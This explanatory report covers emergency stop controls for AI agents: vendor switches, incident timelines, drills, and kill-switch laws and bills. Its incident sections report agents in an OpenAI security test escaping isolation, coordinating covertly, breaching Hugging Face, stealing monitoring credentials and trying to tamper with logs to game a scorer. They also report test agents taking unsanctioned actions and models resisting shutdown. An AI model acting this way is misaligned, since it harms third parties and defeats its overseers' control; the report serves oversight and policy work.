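| | Okta | Microsoft | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Administrators | Administrators with the right role; sponsors can disable their own agents | Authorised administrators |
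| What it affects | One agent, and possibly others that share its authorization server | One agent, one blueprint's agents, or every agent identity in the organisation | The chosen agent; the relaunch block can cover one machine or a group |
| How to reverse it | Presumably by re-enabling the three records | An owner or administrator re-enables the agent, or an administrator turns off the policy | A person reinstates access |

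### Work already under way

Okta, Microsoft and CrowdStrike don't explain what their switches do to queued jobs or half-finished transactions. What happens to them depends largely on how the organisation built the agent.

After an administrator disables an agent, a queued job fails if it has to request a new token when it starts. A job stored with a token can run until the token expires, and a job with its own account can run as usual. Someone should inspect the queue before an administrator re-enables the agent, because every waiting job may then start at once, including the ones that caused the problem.

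A sub-agent, which another agent starts to handle part of a task, stops getting tokens if it shares the disabled identity but can continue if it has its own. In Entra ID, disabling a blueprint applies to both agents if both were created from it. CrowdStrike's switch would affect the sub-agent only if its model requests pass through the gateway and the block applies to them.

#### Borrowed user credentials

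An agent acting on a person's behalf can receive a token with that person's identity and permissions. According to Entra Diff, Conditional Access policies aimed at agent identities don't cover such requests, because Entra ID treats the user as the one making the request. An organisation that wants to stop this access needs the third policy, which blocks users from signing in to agents. Disabling the individual agent should also prevent it from getting more of these tokens.

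A coding agent on a developer's laptop often uses the developer's own keys and may have no identity record to disable. To stop it, somebody has to revoke the developer's credentials, which also interrupts the developer's work. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes how administrators can now revoke one type of credential for a user, such as personal access tokens, and leave the rest. This reduces the disruption only if they know which type the agent was using.

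#### Half-finished transactions

Suppose an agent handles refunds by marking an order as refunded in one system and sending the money through another. An administrator disables the agent's identity at 12:05, but its token for the payment system lasts until 12:20 and its token for the order system lasts until 12:50. Between 12:20 and 12:50, the agent can mark orders as refunded but can't send the money, so disabling its identity makes the records wrong even though the agent is working as intended.

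Cancelling tokens early can also interrupt work. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes a connector that copies account information from Entra ID. If an administrator disables the connector's record during a long operation, the operation fails. The documentation doesn't cover what happens to the data the connector has already copied.

A database can usually undo its own incomplete changes, but it can't reverse a payment in another company's system. The agent's builders should record each completed step outside the agent and give each payment a unique number, so that a retry can't send the money twice. If nothing harmful is happening, the administrator can block new tasks and let the current one finish before revoking access. If the agent is deleting live data, stopping it immediately matters more than letting a transaction finish.

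### Manual or automatic triggers

Okta and CrowdStrike leave the decision to revoke access to a person. Okta has automatic triggers on its roadmap, and until they arrive it advises customers to set up alerts and a written response plan. At one call every ten seconds, as in the earlier example, an agent can make 120 more calls if a person takes 20 minutes to read an alert and find the right page.

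Microsoft's Entra ID can automatically refuse tokens to agents it rates as risky, although Microsoft's post describes this as a preview feature. Microsoft bases the rating on signs such as a spike in sign-ins or access to unfamiliar services. It calculates the rating after the activity, and the block takes effect when the agent next asks for a token, so a fast-moving agent may finish before either step. Another preview feature automatically disables agents that have been idle for 90 days, and a mistake there does little harm because nobody was using the agent.

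Other companies offer automatic stops or the parts to build them. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that Trust3 AI's product can stop an agent when its security score falls below a set level. Rencore's *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365* lists a "kill switch" that disables a Microsoft blueprint through software, so an organisation could trigger a similar switch from its own alerts.

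False alarms are the main argument against automatic stops. Suppose a hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents, and one misbehaves each day. Its monitoring system flags 90% of misbehaving agents and 1% of the others. It would catch the misbehaving agent nine days out of ten, but it would also flag about ten harmless agents a day. If every flag triggered a stop, about 11 of every 12 stops would hit an agent that had done nothing wrong.

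IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that a shutdown can disrupt critical services, and that it may be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer has authority to order one. An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic shutdown could also set one off to take a service offline.

The best automatic response depends on how quickly the agent can do harm and how much disruption a mistaken stop would cause. An automatic stop suits an agent that drafts reports, because a false alarm only delays a document. For an agent that processes payments, it is better to restrict it automatically, such as by blocking transfers above a certain amount, while a person decides whether to stop it altogether. If nobody is on call at night to make that decision, the agent's access should expire at the end of the working day.

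## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: stopping many agents

The switches from Okta, Microsoft and CrowdStrike can't help until a person or software notices that an agent needs stopping. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week after it ended, and by then Hugging Face had contained it.

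OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. Some of the usual safeguards were off to measure the most the models could do. Agents in these tests got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers.

About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* attributes these figures to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research,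 an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' behaviour, so the dates and times of the company's response come mainly from OpenAI.

### From the attack to the first stop

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
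| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about activity on its own servers |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

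At first, nobody connected the alert on 19 July with Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

OpenAI began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a service where OpenAI keeps credentials. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, which is a good reason to keep a kill switch's credentials somewhere else. At 17:34, three minutes before the first stops, an agent completed the challenge it had been working on.

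The alert came on a Sunday, just after five in the morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI doesn't say whether the timing slowed the response. Those five and a half hours were less than 3% of the time since the agents had first got into Hugging Face's systems. A faster switch would have made little difference, because for most of that time nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use one.

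### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic in the research environment. Responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

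Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June responders were already looking at the right run, but they may have been less alarmed because a test of hacking skills normally produces suspicious traffic.

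OpenAI intervened in early July. Heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal server on 4 July, and the next day responders found signs that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement with tighter restrictions. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, which the June responders had seen, or didn't understand its significance. The security evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. It would have been safer to keep the evaluations off until somebody could explain what the agents had been doing together.

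OpenAI has since made stopping the default when staff are unsure. It is extending a system that monitors models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers an alert.

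Under this rule, doubt alone would have been enough to pause the run on 27 June. False alarms will interrupt more tests, but in research a mistaken pause mostly causes delay.

OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports preliminary experiments in which Codex's automatic reviewer, which wasn't used in these evaluations, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for. They cover only detection, which didn't lead to a stop in June.

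According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents also tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test's scorer accept cheating. OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter the record of the agents' tool use, but none of them changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

### What OpenAI shut down

Responders first ended the active ExploitGym runs. By 20 July they had blocked new ones, so nobody could restart the evaluation by mistake. That day they disabled 311 repositories that had served as the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also blocked outbound network access from the research environment, at first completely.

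Ending the runs would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in storage. This did not depend on the earlier agents still running. After stopping many agents, somebody therefore has to revoke their tokens and also find and remove the accounts, files and credentials they left behind.

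Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and the company had locked away the model files. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another, low-traffic version from the same family that the earlier shutdown had missed. A company-wide switch depends on a complete list of what it has to stop, and OpenAI was still finding gaps in its list ten days after the first stops.

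As of the August report, ExploitGym was still disabled inside OpenAI, and even lower-risk security evaluations needed clearance to resume. OpenAI decides on restarts one workload at a time, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review. It is also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task, which suggests that responders in July had no single control that could do this.

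### How long discovery took in other cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape.

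AISI's monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, although it had far fewer agents to deal with.

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator found out | Delay from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's security tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | Three days |
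| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurer (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | By 30 July | Up to about four months |

An incident's discovery and disclosure dates often differ. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, but that date doesn't show how much earlier it found them. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it published its account. OpenAI made the connection four days later and disclosed it the next day. The difference matters because an operator can use a switch as soon as it discovers an incident, but other organisations can't start checking their own systems until someone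 discloses it.

AISI's quick stop came three days after the first unsanctioned actions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so its general security monitoring caught the activity. During those three days, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project's own approval step stopped it when the human maintainer refused the code. AISI later had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there.

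### The NCSC's advice on emergency controls

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice is voluntary, whereas bills introduced after the incident would require stop functions.

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than stopping the agent's process. Organisations should also be able to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agent and the systems that run its model.

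Blocking both the network and the model works better than blocking either alone, because a network block doesn't protect local files and a model block doesn't stop programs that are already running. A complete network block also cuts agents off from a model in somebody else's cloud, but an organisation that hosts its own model needs a separate way to cut them off. This applies at the NCSC's strictest level of network restriction, where the model is hosted locally and there is no external network access.

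Agents must also be unable to reverse the network cut. OpenAI says it now has controls designed to prevent research workloads, or services they have compromised, from changing their own network limits.

The NCSC also recommends a separate identity for each agent, which lets responders cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

To help organisations notice trouble sooner, the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and naming the people responsible for each agent. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using network addresses that anyone can look up. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whom to call. If the traffic had been traceable, OpenAI might have found out days earlier. Traceable addresses wouldn't help with an agent that disguises where its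 traffic comes from, as one did in AISI's tests.

After the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough by itself. An emergency cutoff does not undo what the agent did before someone used it.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations hold a stand-down drill before giving agents access to their systems. The organisation would tell the agents to stop, then check that they have stopped and can no longer reach any system. The drill should use agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together.

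This proposal tests both whether a model obeys an order to stop and whether the organisation can cut it off regardless, which would be better tested separately. If every agent obeys, the drill succeeds even when the kill switch is broken. Some drills should therefore use the switch without telling the model anything. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is something like self-preservation or only training to finish tasks combined with unclear instructions. The organisation needs a switch that works whichever explanation is right.

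In a realistic drill, 50 agents might work on a harmless shared task in a copy of the company's systems, with jobs waiting in a queue and several long programs already running. Someone uses the kill switch, and the team measures the time until the last request reaches any service. The times should come from the services' logs, not from the agents. An hour later, the team checks whether anything has started again.

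A pass would show that the switch reached every agent in the drill, and how quickly, with the software and permissions in use that day. The organisation would need to repeat the drill after a major change to any of these. A pass wouldn't show that the switch reaches agents missing from the organisation's list, like the model version that OpenAI shut down on 29 July. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, assuming that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency.

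An ordinary drill also begins with the order to stop, so it doesn't test whether anyone would have given that order in time. The team could test this by having one agent do something harmless but forbidden, without warning the staff on call, and measuring how long it takes someone to notice and decide to stop the agents. OpenAI might have passed an ordinary drill in June, because the failure on the 27th was the decision to let the run continue.

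## Laws and bills that would require a stop function

In most industries, the law doesn't yet require an organisation to be able to stop its AI agents. Financial firms have a comparable duty for software that trades on their behalf. The EU has adopted such a requirement for some AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. In the US, the Hugging Face attack prompted a bill that would impose one on developers of the largest models.

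### Trading algorithms

A trading algorithm decides what to buy or sell, and at what price, with little or no human involvement. Since January 2018, Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that use these algorithms to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the markets they are connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

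The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. With this information, the firm can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others in place.

Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades or prevent the algorithm from placing new orders. Other articles of the regulation partly address this. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does at any time. High-frequency traders have to keep records of their orders for five years.

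The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject certain orders before they get there, such as orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to be duplicates. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch. Brokers have to keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year.

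#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, was already subject to that rule when its order-routing software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived, that server kept sending out orders even after the customers' orders had been filled.

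While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a software error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers send faulty orders too.

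The SEC found that Knight had no adequate written procedure for responding to such an incident. It also found that the account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit that Knight hadn't linked to any automatic control. An automatic block at that limit would have been more useful than a button to cancel unexecuted orders, because the orders were executing so quickly. Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case.

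Knight's staff needed to stop the system before they understood what was wrong. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for investigating severe alerts follows the same principle. But at Knight's rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million. A firm should base the time allowed for diagnosis on how fast its software can do damage.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Cutting off access may not satisfy this requirement if it leaves work half-finished. An agent that processes refunds, for example, might need to complete or reverse the current refund before stopping.

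The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Market surveillance authorities can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous system.

High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the provider and the user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For other systems, a company could keep logs that meet the general requirements without recording who approved an action.

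Whether an agent is high-risk depends mostly on its use. The Act's list includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and safety components of critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, can also be high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that fixes bugs in a company's website would not.

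These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As of December 2026, Article 14 is law, but companies don't yet have to comply with it.

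### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which was introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers a system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. DHS would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, so it could change these thresholds.

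A covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model or disabling one capability.

#### What would justify an order

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four types: unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, concealment of the model's actions or capabilities from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

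*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this last type as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. The bill's broader definition covers any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum level of harm. One of its examples is a system that changes its own safety restrictions without authorisation. On a literal reading, this could include a coding agent that loosens its own permission rules, even if it does nothing else wrong. The company would have 15 days to report it.

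But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. It doesn't define "other structured testing", however, so OpenAI could argue that the test hadn't ended. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

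#### What happens after an order

If DHS orders a company to shut down a model, the company must comply as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and operating data, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS must then verify this, for example by inspecting the company's premises.

The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If DHS doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied under the bill. The model could therefore be off for a week before this appeal ends. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, without waiting for DHS's answer.

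The duty to preserve operating data begins only with the order. The bill doesn't require companies to keep any particular log before then, so investigators might find that the company never recorded what they need. The EU's logging rules are stronger in this respect.

The House AI "kill switch" bill sets a maximum penalty of $20 million for each day that a company violates the emergency provisions, and $2 million a day for other violations. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* instead gives the maximum as $20 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million earns about $1.4 million a day, so it would have a strong reason to obey an emergency order. One with revenue of $40 billion earns about $110 million a day and might be tempted to pay the penalty while it fights the order. DHS could also ask the attorney general to take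 such a company to court.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected.

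The Senate can still consider Kennedy's bill in the ordinary way, because an objection blocks only the fast route. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* can therefore mislead readers when it says Paul "officially killed" Kennedy's attempt. The day before Paul's objection, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the plan as an introduction, not a request for passage. Both accounts can be right, because a senator can introduce a bill and ask for consent to pass it on the same day.

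In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations that include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. Newsom's administration also issued an executive order on AI in 2026, but executive orders mainly direct state agencies, and a lasting duty on private companies would normally need a statute.

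The day after California's announcement, three members of the House published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The UK government rejected a proposed amendment on the subject.

| Law or proposal | Who must have the switch | Who may order its use | What it must stop | What someone must record | Status in December 2026 |
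|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules | Investment firms that use trading algorithms | The firm | Unexecuted orders | The source of each order | In force |
| US market access rule | Brokers with direct market access; they need automatic blocks, not a kill switch | The broker sets the limits | Orders that break preset limits | A description of the controls | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system | The system, in a safe state | Automatic event logs | Adopted; applies from December 2027 |
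| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | The company or DHS | The model, or access to it | Incidents; weights and operating data after an order | In committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models in the US | The company | The model | Not known | Fast-track request blocked in September |
| California's recommendations | AI developers | The state | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | No bill passed |

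### The case for a legal duty

Supporters argue that recent incidents show the danger of relying on companies' promises. Lieu said in an interview that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Kennedy believes people must be able to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable, and that another congressional study would only cause delay.

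OpenAI's incomplete shutdown of its research models in July supports part of this argument. A legal duty, backed by inspections, would give companies a reason to keep a complete list of their models and test the switch before an emergency. It would do less to prevent a failure like OpenAI's earlier one, when the company did not recognise that its agents needed stopping.

Another argument for a legal duty is that a company that shuts down its own model loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor, so it has a motive to wait for more evidence. Kennedy's bill is weak on this point because it would require the switch but let the company decide when to use it, while the House bill would give that decision to someone without the same motive.

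### Objections and replies

#### Essential services may depend on the model

Rand Paul, who blocked John Kennedy's bill, warned that a broad mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, agreed with the block. Paul's concern about scope applies more to Kennedy's bill than to the House bill, whose thresholds exclude most medical software.

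A hospital's software may run on a model that is large enough to qualify. If DHS shut that model down, the hospital would lose its software even though it had done nothing wrong. The House bill partly addresses this problem by requiring orders to be proportionate. When DHS writes the rules, it must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

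A backup works only if somebody has tested it with the services that depend on it, and an earlier version of the model may have the same fault. Hospitals and other essential services should therefore have a way to work without the model. They need one for ordinary outages anyway.

#### The switch can't reach every copy

Semafor notes that advanced models may resist a shutdown, for example by copying themselves elsewhere, which could make a switch hard to implement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, so the switch could work only on systems the company controls. It would also have no effect on copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

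SB 1047 applied its shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled. Such a limited switch is still useful because most people use the largest models through the developer's own service, and running a copy takes a lot of specialised hardware. The House bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a covered incident, which would let DHS act before a copy spreads. But a kill switch is a poor remedy for open-weight models. Their developers have to assess the danger before release because they can't recall the model afterwards.

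#### Officials could misuse the power

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. The House bill requires DHS to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, report the order to Congress and keep it proportionate. But DHS decides the first appeal against its own order, and a company could lose many customers before a court rules. Requiring a judge to approve any order that lasts longer than a few days would be a better safeguard and wouldn't slow the first response.

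Some triggers are vague, which makes misuse easier. Bureau of AI objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. The House bill has clear figures for deaths and economic damage, but its definition of loss of control includes "another high-stakes context", which leaves officials a lot of discretion. A precise definition, however, may not fit the next emergency. The bill could keep broad triggers for mild measures, such as limiting one capability, and require stronger evidence for a complete shutdown.

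An attacker might also try to use the switch. The House bill reduces this risk by giving DHS no direct access to companies' servers, so there is no single government-run switch to take over. Each company would still have to protect its own switch and check that an order really came from DHS.

### Stopping a model and stopping an agent

The House bill is about stopping a developer's model, whereas the NCSC's advice and the products from Okta, Microsoft and CrowdStrike are mainly about stopping an organisation's own agents. Suppose a retailer's agent, which runs on another company's model, starts cancelling customers' orders by mistake. The House bill wouldn't require the retailer to have a kill switch, because the retailer doesn't sell access to the model.

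The developer would have to be able to suspend the retailer's account, which would stop the agent from making new decisions. But the developer might not notice the problem, because each cancellation looks like an ordinary request. The retailer and the services it uses would still have to revoke the agent's access tokens and stop any programs it had started.

Shutting down the whole model would stop the agent and every other customer's agents. This makes sense if the fault is in the model and could affect any customer, but not if one retailer gave its agent bad instructions or too much access.

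EU law distinguishes more clearly between individual AI systems and general-purpose models. Article 14 of the AI Act covers a particular high-risk system and the people who oversee it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which many different products can use. Under those rules, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

An organisation that depends on someone else's model should therefore be able to stop its agents without the developer's help, and have a plan for losing the model without warning. It can test that plan by blocking access to the model for an hour and checking which work stops, which agents switch to another model, and whether their approval rules still apply after the switch.
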